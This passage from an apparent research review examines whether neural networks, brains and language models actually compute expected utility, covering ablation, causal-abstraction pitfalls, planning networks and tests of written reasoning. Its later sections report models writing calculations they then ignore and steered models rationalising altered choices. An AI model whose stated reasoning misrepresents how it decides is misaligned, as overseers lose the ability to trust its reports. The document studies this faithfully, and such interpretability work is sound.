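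Language models do have backup pathways of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another layer partly compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a component's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit with the drop in that logit when the component is removed. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up about 0.3.

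*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this apparent repair comes from components that already offset the head in the unaltered network. They may, for example, subtract 0.3 from the logit whenever the head adds 0.5. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.2 without any backup taking over.

On either explanation, a small effect from removing a component is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. A second copy of *P_B* could also distort an interchange intervention. Suppose the network averages two copies and the researcher raises only one, from 50% to 60%. Under the algorithm, B should now be worth 8.4 and win, but the network's average is 55%, so it values B at 7.7 and still chooses A. To avoid this, the researcher can use a probe to look for other copies and swap them all at once.

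### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation may achieve a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

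They also started from two algorithms and searched the network for places where interchange interventions matched them perfectly. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to about four gates.

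If the expected-utility calculation fits in several places, the claim that the network performs it may still hold, although nobody can say exactly where. But if expected utility and an attribute-by-attribute rule both fit perfectly, the experiment hasn't supported one over the other. A researcher should therefore run the same search for the strongest rival mechanisms and report how well each one fits.

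Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit will solve the problem, since a correct explanation could easily need one more component than a wrong one. They suggest combining several criteria and requiring evidence that the excluded parts don't matter. They also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a model's choices, but two equally useful explanations could still differ on whether the model multiplies.

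XOR also has only four possible inputs, which makes it unusually easy to find many different algorithms that explain how a network computes it. A network that chooses between gambles can be tested with many probabilities, values and numbers of options, so a researcher has many more chances to refute a wrong algorithm. We don't know whether these tests would rule out all but one algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues rightly say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

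### Mappings that fit any network

A more flexible search can make almost any algorithm fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping between activations and variables can take any reversible form, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different activations. The mapping can then work like a lookup table that identifies the input from the activations and picks new activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts.

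Their experiments suggest that this happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random, untrained weights, which couldn't do the task. A perfect score from such a mapping is therefore no evidence that a model calculates expected utility.

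The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly as the model got better at the task. But a linear search will miss a probability that the network stores in a non-linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained language model, although researchers had found one in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

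The researcher can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, where the search should fail, and test the mapping on outcomes that were not in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the flexible mapping no longer worked well.

### Interventions that create their own effects

An intervention can also put a network into a state that it would never reach on its own. Some steering experiments multiply an internal quantity by as much as 15. If a network's activations normally represent chances between 0% and 100%, pushing them far beyond that range may change the choice by disrupting something else. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods, including interchange interventions, produce unnatural activations. Even activations that are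 normal individually can form an abnormal combination. For example, if every 70% gamble in the test set has a small prize, putting a 70% chance beside a large prize creates a combination absent from the test set. Pairing every probability with every prize in the test set helps prevent this.

An unusual state can be harmless, because the change may lie in directions that don't affect the output. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, tries to separate harmless cases from harmful ones. It flags an activation whose distance from the average is more than twice the normal spread, then treats it as harmful if the swap changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. A fixed threshold needs care, because distance grows with the number of dimensions. With 100 independent activations, an ordinary state is about 10 units from the average.

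Another remedy adds a penalty during the search to keep the altered activations close to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the penalty reduces unnatural activity in general without targeting the harmful part. The paper uses cases where the right answer is known to test methods of detecting harmful interventions.

A linear search can also produce what *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose two numbers describe the relevant part of a network's activity. The first is B's chance of winning, which nothing later in the network uses. The second is 0 in every normal decision, but raising it would push the model towards B. The base is then (0.5, 0) and the source is (0.7, 0).

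Swapping the first number alone has no effect on the model's choice. But the search may find the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. Swapping the activity along this direction moves the base to (0.6, 0.1), and the second number pushes the model towards B. A higher probability in the source produces a stronger push, so the model seems to use the probability even though it never does.

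Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their interventions. The dispute is partly about whether an explanation may use directions that have no effect by themselves. To support a claim about what the network normally computes, it makes sense to test each direction separately as well as in combination.

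Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the second direction can be one the network uses all the time for something else, rather than a dormant one, which makes the problem harder to dismiss. They trained an intervention on a language model so that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the model favoured "is" or "are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't normally follow one. The intervention had connected a direction that separates men from women to one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

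Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible-looking case in Llama 3.1 8B's addition. For 27 + 64, the model has to carry a 1 to reach 91. Replacing the supposed "carry" state with one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should give 81, and such replacements often worked. But when they removed the two directions involved, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The model could evidently add without this state, although a backup mechanism may have hidden some of the damage.

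They recommend checking where ordinary inputs lie as well as what happens when a researcher moves them. They examined a real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, and found that sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model produces plural verbs. In the two false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. If a network really uses B's chance, unaltered decisions where B has a 70% chance should already lie further towards choosing B than otherwise identical decisions where B has a 50% chance.

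The multiplication test also gives some protection. In the two-number example, the push towards B is 0.1 whether the prize is worth 14 or 2. If a push of that size always has the same effect, B's worth rises equally in both cases, as it would under an additive rule. The test is less reliable if the borrowed direction interacts with the prize. For instance, a direction that makes the model more willing to gamble might have a larger effect when the prize is large. The researcher would then have to remove the supposed probability state and check that the model stops responding properly to the odds.

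## How far the calculation has been traced in trained networks and in brains

Researchers can follow a whole decision from input to output in a small network trained to choose between rewards. In one of the most complete attempts, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) built networks loosely modelled on the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area behind the eyes that responds to rewards. They then looked for where each network assigns values to its options and where it compares them.

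### A network that chooses between goods

Each network has 256 artificial neurons with recurrent connections, which means that the neurons repeatedly pass activity back to one another. As in the cortex, about 80% of the neurons can only excite others and the rest can only inhibit them. The network chooses among five goods, A to E. Each good has a fixed value per unit, which the network never sees. It receives only the quantity and probability of each good on offer. The expected value of an offer is

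$$V = \rho \times q \times p$$

where *ρ* is the good's value per unit, *q* is the quantity and *p* is the probability of receiving it. For example, an offer of 4 units of a good worth 2 each at a 60% chance is worth 4.8. The network has to learn *ρ* from the rewards it receives.

Battista and colleagues trained 20 networks on five tasks at once. In the simplest, the network chooses between guaranteed quantities of two goods. The other four add probabilities, and the network chooses between two offers, between two bundles of goods, among three offers, or between two offers shown one after the other, which requires remembering the first. The bundle task is especially relevant to expected utility because it requires adding the expected values of the goods, so a bundle whose goods have expected values of 5 and 2 is worth 7.

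Training ended when a network completed at least 99% of trials and picked the more valuable offer in at least 90% of those. The trained networks' choices fitted the formula for *V* with *p* raised to a power *γ*, and the fitted values of the goods closely matched the true ones. The average *γ* was about 1, but individual networks ranged from 0.8 to 1.2. At a *γ* of 1.2, a 50% chance counts as 44%.

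This looks like a departure from expected utility, which weights each outcome by its actual probability. But for an offer with a single prize, raising the whole formula to the power 1/*γ* leaves the ranking of offers unchanged and gives

$$p \times (\rho q)^{1/\gamma}$$

The same choices therefore fit an expected utility maximiser whose utility rises less steeply for larger prizes. Bundles can distinguish the two descriptions, because a power of a sum isn't the sum of the powers.

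### Where the network values and compares

To find where valuation happens, Battista and colleagues set every recurrent connection to zero. The networks could no longer choose between offers, but their input-driven activity still carried information about each offer's value. The researchers concluded that the network computes each offer's value as the inputs arrive, and that the recurrent connections then compare the values.

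They trained 50 more networks on the risky offers alone, with the value of good C set at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. When C was worth more, the networks developed stronger connections from the input that carried its quantity. The average strength of these connections was linearly related to the network's preference for C (*R*² = 0.84).

This suggests that the network stores the value of a good in its connections. The activations then reflect how that value affects a particular offer, but may never contain the value per unit by itself, so a researcher who looked only at activations could miss it. But the experiment changed the rewards during training, which altered both the connections and the choices. A more direct test would be to strengthen the connections from C in a trained network and check whether its preference for C rises by the predicted amount.

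The comparison depends on inhibition. Neurons that favour one good, C, excite inhibitory neurons that suppress those favouring the competing good, E, and vice versa. A small lead for one good therefore grows until the network chooses that good. The outputs began to favour the eventual choice while the offers were still on display, well before the network was allowed to respond.

Battista and colleagues tested this account by silencing groups of neurons. Choices became much less accurate in all five tasks when they silenced the neurons whose activity falls as value rises, which on this account result from the inhibition. Accuracy on the risky offers also fell when they silenced the excitatory neurons that track the value of the chosen offer. These results show that the network uses neurons that carry value, but silencing a group also removes everything else its neurons do.

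### Whether the network multiplies

An artificial neuron adds its inputs, so multiplication needs some explaining. The neurons in these networks stay silent until their total input passes a threshold, and then respond in proportion to the excess. Suppose we measure quantity as a share of its maximum, so that both *q* and *p* run from 0 to 1, and a neuron outputs

$$r = \max(0,\; q + p - 1)$$

This neuron outputs 1 when quantity and probability are both 1, and 0 whenever either is 0, matching their product. It is inaccurate at intermediate values. When both are 0.5, for example, it outputs 0 instead of 0.25. Adding neurons with different weights and thresholds can reduce the error, so a large enough group can approximate multiplication closely.

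To see whether the trained networks do this, Battista and colleagues examined the two directions in which activity varied most in the networks without recurrent connections. The product of quantity and probability explained activity along these directions significantly better than their sum did.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The neuron above responds only to the sum of *q* and *p*, yet if both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the product accounts for about 93% of the variation in its output and the sum for only 75%. The neuron gives the same output for a quantity of 0.9 with a probability of 0.3 as for 0.6 with 0.6, although the products are 0.27 and 0.36. The simplified model that Battista and colleagues offer as proof that such neurons can approximate multiplication has the same problem, because every neuron in it gives quantity and probability equal weight.

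Battista and colleagues put more weight on a test of generalisation. They trained ten new networks on a restricted set of risky offers. In half of the trials, both probabilities were 0.5 and the quantities varied. In the other half, both quantities were half their maximum and the probabilities varied. They then tested the networks on offers in which quantity and probability both varied freely. The networks still chose well, with a slight drop in accuracy, and the fitted values and risk attitudes stayed about the same. The researchers call this conclusive evidence that the networks multiply, and argue that a rule based on addition would fail.

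The restricted offers don't support such a strong conclusion. In every training trial, either *q* or *p* was 0.5 for each offer, and whenever that is true,

$$q \times p = 0.5q + 0.5p - 0.25$$

An additive rule therefore matches the average reward perfectly throughout training. The two rules can disagree only on the new offers, such as these:

| Offer | Quantity (share of maximum) | Probability | Product | Sum |
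|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

A network that multiplies quantity by probability takes Y, and one that adds them takes X. But such conflicts are uncommon, since adding picks the more valuable offer about 92% of the time when quantity and probability vary evenly and independently. An adding network would also show a slight drop in accuracy on the new offers. Because it treats quantity and probability alike, its fitted values and risk attitude would stay the same too.

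None of this shows that the networks add instead of multiplying. The 20 networks trained on all five tasks did receive rewards for offers like X and Y, so learning the product would have increased their reward. Scoring the networks only on offers where adding and multiplying lead to different choices would show which rule they use.

### The evidence at each level

The networks do better on reuse than on combination. Battista and colleagues grouped the neurons of one network by the tasks in which they were most active, and found one group that was active in every task and others that specialised. Silencing the shared group badly impaired all five tasks, while silencing the group that specialised in sequential offers mainly impaired that task. In a separate experiment, networks trained only on choices among three offers could immediately handle choices between two, with or without probabilities.

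| Level | What Battista and colleagues found | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Networks pick the most valuable offer in over 90% of trials | A comparison with simpler rules that score nearly as well |
| Presence | Activity tracks the value of offers, and connections reflect the value of goods | A probability that the network works out for itself |
| Use | Silencing neurons that carry value impairs choice | A change to one quantity that moves the choice by a predicted amount |
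| Combination | A product explains activity better than a sum, and inhibition picks a winner | A test on offers where multiplying and adding disagree |
| Reuse | The same neurons serve five tasks | Decisions that aren't choices among the same few goods |

The design also makes the task easier than it would be for a language model. The network receives each probability as a separate numerical input, so it never has to estimate probabilities from evidence. Its values come directly from the reward in training, and one of its outputs had to learn to predict that reward, which encouraged the network to represent value whether or not choosing required it.

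In language models, experiments have so far produced only separate findings about parts of the calculation, such as the direction in Gemma that affects which task it picks and the probabilities of hidden states in several open models. None of the language model experiments described in earlier sections shows a model multiplying the probability of an outcome by its own value for that outcome.

### Choosing without separate stages

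A network can also choose well between gambles without separating valuation from comparison. Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018), in *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, trained a network with no recurrent connections. Its four inputs are the size and probability of the left and right rewards. Three layers of 20 units lead to two outputs, one for each gamble, and the network chooses the gamble with the higher output. They trained the output for the chosen gamble to predict the reward that followed.

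On average, the 300 networks chose the better gamble 85% of the time, close to what monkeys achieve in similar tasks. More than 80% of the units responded to the size of the reward, its probability, its position and the final choice. The units didn't divide into groups that handled one gamble each.

Balasubramani and colleagues then looked for units that represented expected value alone. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 at probabilities of 80%, 40%, 20% and 10% all have an expected value of 0.16, so such a unit should respond equally to all four gambles. They found no such unit in any layer.

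Comparison was already under way in the first layer, and no single layer separated it from valuation. First-layer units that responded positively to the value of the left gamble tended to respond negatively to the value of the right one, with a correlation of −0.58. By the third layer, the correlation was −0.93.

This network resembles the "seamless" model imagined earlier, which makes good choices without separate states for probability and value. But the search covered only single units, and a combination of many units could still represent expected value. Both the size and the probability of the reward could be recovered from the combined activity of the units in any layer. The 85% accuracy is also little evidence that the network multiplies size by probability, since adding them would pick the better gamble about nine times in ten.

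This network's choices got gradually worse as Balasubramani and colleagues silenced more of its units, from 5% of a layer to 75%, and the most difficult choices worsened most. In a network like this, impaired choice after damage to some units doesn't show that those units have a separate job.

The two kinds of network may differ partly because of how they were trained. Balasubramani and colleagues acknowledge that their network performs only one task, and that a network with more varied tasks might develop more specialised parts. Battista and colleagues did find specialised neurons after training on five tasks, though most task-related neurons responded to a mixture of variables. Neurons that clearly specialised in one variable appeared when the researchers restricted the analysis to the neurons with the strongest responses.

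### Networks that plan

Researchers have traced planning further than the weighing of uncertain outcomes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. Pushing a box into a corner may make the puzzle impossible, so looking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how the game works.

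Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes predicted this far better from the network's activations than from the picture of the board. The predictions for all the squares together formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

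These routes changed as the network ran. In one example, it began with an obvious route, detected that it was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues altered the internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed with them, so the plans helped determine what the agent did.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans. The network stores future moves in particular channels of its activity, and its connections extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it. The connections that extend a route also encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a learned model of the game.

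Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied how the neural network of the chess program Leela handles difficult puzzles in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Replacing the activations on a single square had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of immediate move when a later move in the winning line would land on that square. Disabling a single connection between two squares in one part of the network also had a large effect. They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

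Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that when the network misses a solution, learned priors override its look-ahead, rather than the look-ahead itself failing. This is much like the "erratic" model described earlier, which calculates correctly and then sometimes follows a habit.

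Unlike the economic networks, the Sokoban networks predict the results of a series of actions. But Sokoban has no chance events, so a plan needs no probabilities. Researchers have decoded planned routes and moves from these networks, but not a measure of how much the network values each result. An agent could have everything found in the Sokoban networks and still have no way to choose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one.

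### The dispute about brains

Neuroscientists have argued for more than two decades about whether brains calculate value. In 1999, Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher reported that neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys fired more before an eye movement when the movement would earn more juice or was more likely to earn it. Reward size and probability are the two quantities needed to calculate expected value. But a better prospect also attracts more attention, which could also make these neurons fire more.

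In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some the value of the chosen juice, and some which juice the monkey chose. Later recordings showed that these neurons kept the same code when the alternatives changed, as expected if they measured value on a fixed scale.

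A computer model shows why such recordings leave room for doubt. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition*, built a network of 500 randomly connected neurons and trained only the connections that lead to the output. In it they found nine of the ten categories of neuron from the 2006 study, and the missing category was rare in monkeys. Neurons that track value can therefore turn up in a circuit that never learned to compute it, because some random mixtures of its inputs resemble value.

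The value signals may also help a network learn rather than choose. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2017) trained one network to make decisions and a second to predict the reward. The second network helped the first to learn, but it plays no part in making a choice once training is over. On the juice task, the second network's units closely resembled neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. About 60% of its active units tracked the value of an offer, 20% the value of the chosen offer and 20% the choice.

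Recordings are more persuasive when they match an independent measurement. In 2014, William Stauffer and colleagues estimated monkeys' utility for juice from their choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts. Dopamine neurons' responses to unexpected juice followed the shape of that utility curve. This is hard to explain by attention alone, but dopamine is widely thought to guide learning, so Song and colleagues' alternative still applies.

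In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between juices. Weak currents raised the apparent value of offers and shifted choices in a predictable direction, and strong currents made choices more erratic. This is good evidence that activity in the area affects choice and isn't only used for learning. But the offers were guaranteed amounts of juice, so the experiment didn't test whether the brain multiplies value by probability.

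Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the evidence could still be explained without value signals anywhere in the brain. Animals could learn directly what to do, or compare options feature by feature, and activity that appears to represent value could instead represent something correlated with it. Hayden also co-authored the paper on the network without separate stages, and Padoa-Schioppa co-authored the one on the network that has them. In 2018, Balasubramani and colleagues considered the evidence for a common scale of value in the orbitofrontal cortex relatively strong, but the question unresolved.

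More recent recordings don't fully fit either account. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) analysed 929 neurons from five brain areas in monkeys that chose between risky offers. Each offer gave a 0% to 100% chance of a medium or large amount of juice. In all five areas, the value of the left offer changed the neurons' combined activity in a different direction from the value of the right offer.

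If the brain represented the values of the left and right offers along the same direction in neural activity, it could register a good offer and a bad one but not which side each was on. If the two directions were completely unrelated, anything it learned about value on the left would be useless on the right. In four of the brain areas, the directions partly overlapped while the offers were on display. Johnston and colleagues argue that this partial overlap keeps each value attached to its position and still preserves some general measure of value. They also found that when monkeys chose badly, the activity tended to look as if the two values had swapped sides, so a poor choice can come from attaching correct values to the wrong options.

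The best evidence that brains keep probability and value separate comes from experiments on monkeys with brain damage, which Peter Rudebeck, Elisabeth Murray and colleagues published in 2017 and Battista and colleagues discuss. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex had trouble choosing by how desirable an outcome was, but could still choose by how available it was. Damage to a neighbouring area, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, had the opposite effect. If availability stands in for probability, these are the separate parts that explicit maximisation needs, although the experiments don't show how the brain combines them. Battista and colleagues suggest that the probability input to their network could represent the output of the ventrolateral area.

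Some economists think that none of this bears on their subject. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that economic theories predict choices and make no claims about the brain, so recordings from neurons can neither support nor refute them. Friedman and Savage took a similar position in 1948. This argument is a reasonable defence of as-if maximisation but not of explicit maximisation.

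## Judging a calculation the model writes out

Reasoning models, which write intermediate steps before they answer, can write out an expected-utility calculation. Researchers have not yet found any language model doing this calculation in its activations. Given the earlier gambles, a reasoning model may write "0.8 × 10 = 8" and "0.5 × 14 = 7", then choose A. The probability and the value appear separately in the text, so a researcher can edit either one.

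But a model might write the same lines to justify a choice it had already made, or write them and then choose B. The text is part of the mechanism only if the choice depends on it in the way the formula requires.

### When a program requires the calculation

In the simplest case, the designers of a system make the calculation compulsory. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built around GPT-4 and other language models. In one test, a farmer has to choose which fruit to plant. The language model lists unknown factors that could affect the farmer's revenue and rates how likely each possible value is, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program turns these ratings into probabilities and uses them to sample possible futures.

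The language model then ranks combinations of fruit and future by how well they serve the farmer's goal. The program converts the rankings into utilities, averages them for each fruit, and picks the fruit with the highest average. Likely futures appear more often in the sample, so this average weights utility by probability.

The whole system explicitly maximises expected utility, because the calculation alone determines its choice. The language model alone doesn't, since ordinary code does the averaging and selecting, as it does in C51. Liu and colleagues also asked the language model to list the unknown factors, estimate their likelihoods and then decide, with no program to do the calculation. When there were many fruits to choose from, this and other simple prompting methods often did worse than random guessing, so writing down probabilities evidently didn't ensure that the model used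 them well.

The forecasts also contributed less to the full system's success than its design suggests. When Liu and colleagues had the program multiply by equal probabilities instead of the forecasts, accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3% with GPT-4, but from 40.8% to 32.5% with Claude 3.

### When a model writes one unprompted

Many models now calculate expected values without a program that makes them do so. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a guaranteed amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one, often within a realistic story. They compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and used other language models to classify the replies.

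Researchers examined 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. All but three of the models had written an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and they seldom miscalculated it. Since they then chose against their own calculations, the presence of a calculation in a reply is weak evidence that it determined the choice.

In one reply, Claude Opus 5 calculated that the riskier of two funds for teachers' pensions had the higher expected return, but chose the safer one because a shortfall would hurt retirees. This could still be expected utility maximisation if a shortfall does retirees more harm than a surplus does them good, but the model didn't write down those utilities.

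Newer models usually follow the calculation more closely. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models have become more consistent because they increasingly choose by expected value. In support, they found that early OpenAI models came closer to expected value when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. Similarly, in a study of 20 models, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that reasoning models tended to choose rationally regardless of the order or framing of the options, which affected conversational models much more.

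These results make it plausible that writing out a calculation changes what some models choose. They are less informative about whether the models weigh outcomes by probability, because Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, where a plain average gives the same answer. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models were far more likely to calculate expected values in civilian scenarios than in military ones.

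### Testing one calculation

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) includes a short example that is convenient for testing. A model can answer a question or decline. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 8, and declining earns nothing. The model is 95% confident, so it writes

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-8) = 0.95 - 0.40 = 0.55$$

and decides to answer. In another sampled output with the same confidence and scoring, a model did no calculation and wrote that the potential loss outweighed the gain.

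To test whether the calculation matters, a researcher can edit it and let the model continue from there.

| Edit | Total that follows | Choice if the model uses the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | Answer |
| Change the confidence to 90% | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | Answer |
| Change the confidence to 85% | 0.85 − 1.20 = −0.35 | Decline |
| Change the product 0.40 to 1.40 | 0.95 − 1.40 = −0.45 | Decline |

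The change to 90% is a control. If the model declines there too, it may be reacting to any drop in confidence or to signs of tampering. The researcher should also cut the text immediately after the edited number, so the model has to finish the calculation itself. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises a related concern that, in navigation, a model given altered reasoning might just copy the words "turn right" from it.

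It helps that the confidence in this example is the model's own estimate. If the prompt had stated a 95% chance, a careful model might notice that 85% was wrong and restore the original figure. A model might also correct the arithmetic error. If it writes "that should be 0.40" and then answers, it is still using the calculation. If it answers without correcting the error, it may be ignoring the calculation.

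Another test is to delete the calculation. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) removes one sentence of a model's reasoning, has the model regenerate a later sentence with randomness switched off, and checks whether the meaning changes. In the quiz, the researcher could remove the whole calculation and vary the penalty. At 95% confidence, the model should answer until the penalty reaches 19 points, because 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. If it stops at 19 with the calculation and at 4 without it, the written calculation affects its decision. If it stops at 19 both times, the network may be able to do the sum internally, and the text may only report the result.

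The switching point without reasoning can also be compared with the written numbers. A model that stops answering at a penalty of 4 is acting as if its confidence were 80%, assuming it values every point equally. Alternatively, its confidence is 95% and it treats losing 4 points as 19 times as bad as gaining 1. In either case, the written calculation doesn't describe how the model chooses when it has to answer at once.

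### Experiments on written steps

I know of no experiment that applies all these tests to expected utility, but researchers have run closely related ones. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write a structured intermediate step, such as a marking scheme, before a final decision. They chose tasks in which the intermediate step fully determines the decision, then edited the step and asked for the decision again.

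Their chemistry task is the most similar to expected utility because the grade is a weighted sum. The model marks six to eight statements about a student's answer as true or false, and each true statement earns a set number of points. Llama 3.1 70B's grade matched its own marks 70% of the time, and matched the marks both before and after an edit 64% of the time. So when it added the marks up correctly, it used them fairly consistently.

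The result was very different when the task was to predict the output of a short computer program. The largest Qwen 3 model's answer matched its written trace of the program 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The model could work out the answer directly from the program, so it had little need for the trace. The edited trace was also wrong about the program, so the model was partly right to ignore it. A model with an easy gamble in its prompt is in a similar position, because it can work out the answer from the prompt and has little need for its written calculation.

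Somov and colleagues found that most of the problem disappeared when an external tool derived the decision from the intermediate step. This is another reason to prefer the *DeLLMa* design when the written numbers are meant to determine the choice. Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning, so their results may not hold for models that reason at length.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares editing the text with changing the activations behind it. The models followed chains of two to six made-up facts and wrote down the result of each step. The researchers used interchange interventions to replace a step's activations with those from a run with one fact altered, then checked whether the final answer changed to the one the altered fact implied.

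Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put activations in the intended place, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations in a random place. Editing the words produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its reasoning. Part of the gap may come from the activation method, since even changing the original fact inside the network worked only 83% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate fell from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six.

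A model can also write the right numbers and then not act on them. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a test from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), in which a model calculates a score for each available action and then picks one. Qwen2.5-7B identified the best of three actions in only 13.7% of steps, and chose that action in 41.6% of those steps. Picking at random would have chosen it a third of the time, so the written scores had little effect on this small model's choices.

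### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for decisions that models make before they write anything. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a search function. A linear probe on the activations just before the first word of reasoning predicted the decision in all four combinations of model and benchmark, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

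They then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. The strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first, and the models often justified the new choice in their reasoning. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool controlled the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music, but the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

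This is good evidence that fluent reasoning can be a rationalisation. It is weaker evidence that the models' decisions were fixed before they began reasoning, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering could have changed the decision at any point. The probe may also have detected obvious features of the task, since some prompts listed no tools.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a comparison probe on the text alone to check for this, and found the opposite pattern in a model that reasons about whether to intervene. Before the reasoning, the probe on the model's activations scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the text. When the model had to decide without reasoning, the activation probe scored 0.997 at the same point in the prompt. The model seems to decide by that point if it can't reason first, and otherwise during the reasoning.

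Probes used partway through the reasoning need a further check, because they may detect the word the model is about to write rather than its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the two by probing just before the model names a wrong candidate answer.

Okcu and colleagues forced the model in their grid world to act before it had written any reasoning, then let it reason and act as usual. Their estimate of what the model valued predicted 29.2% of the early actions and 45.2% of the later ones. Reasoning seems to bring actions closer to those values, though the estimate failed to predict most actions in both cases.

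An early decision doesn't rule out explicit maximisation, because a network could calculate expected utility before it writes anything and then report the calculation accurately. The text would help researchers decide what to look for, but the evidence would have to come from interventions on the activations.

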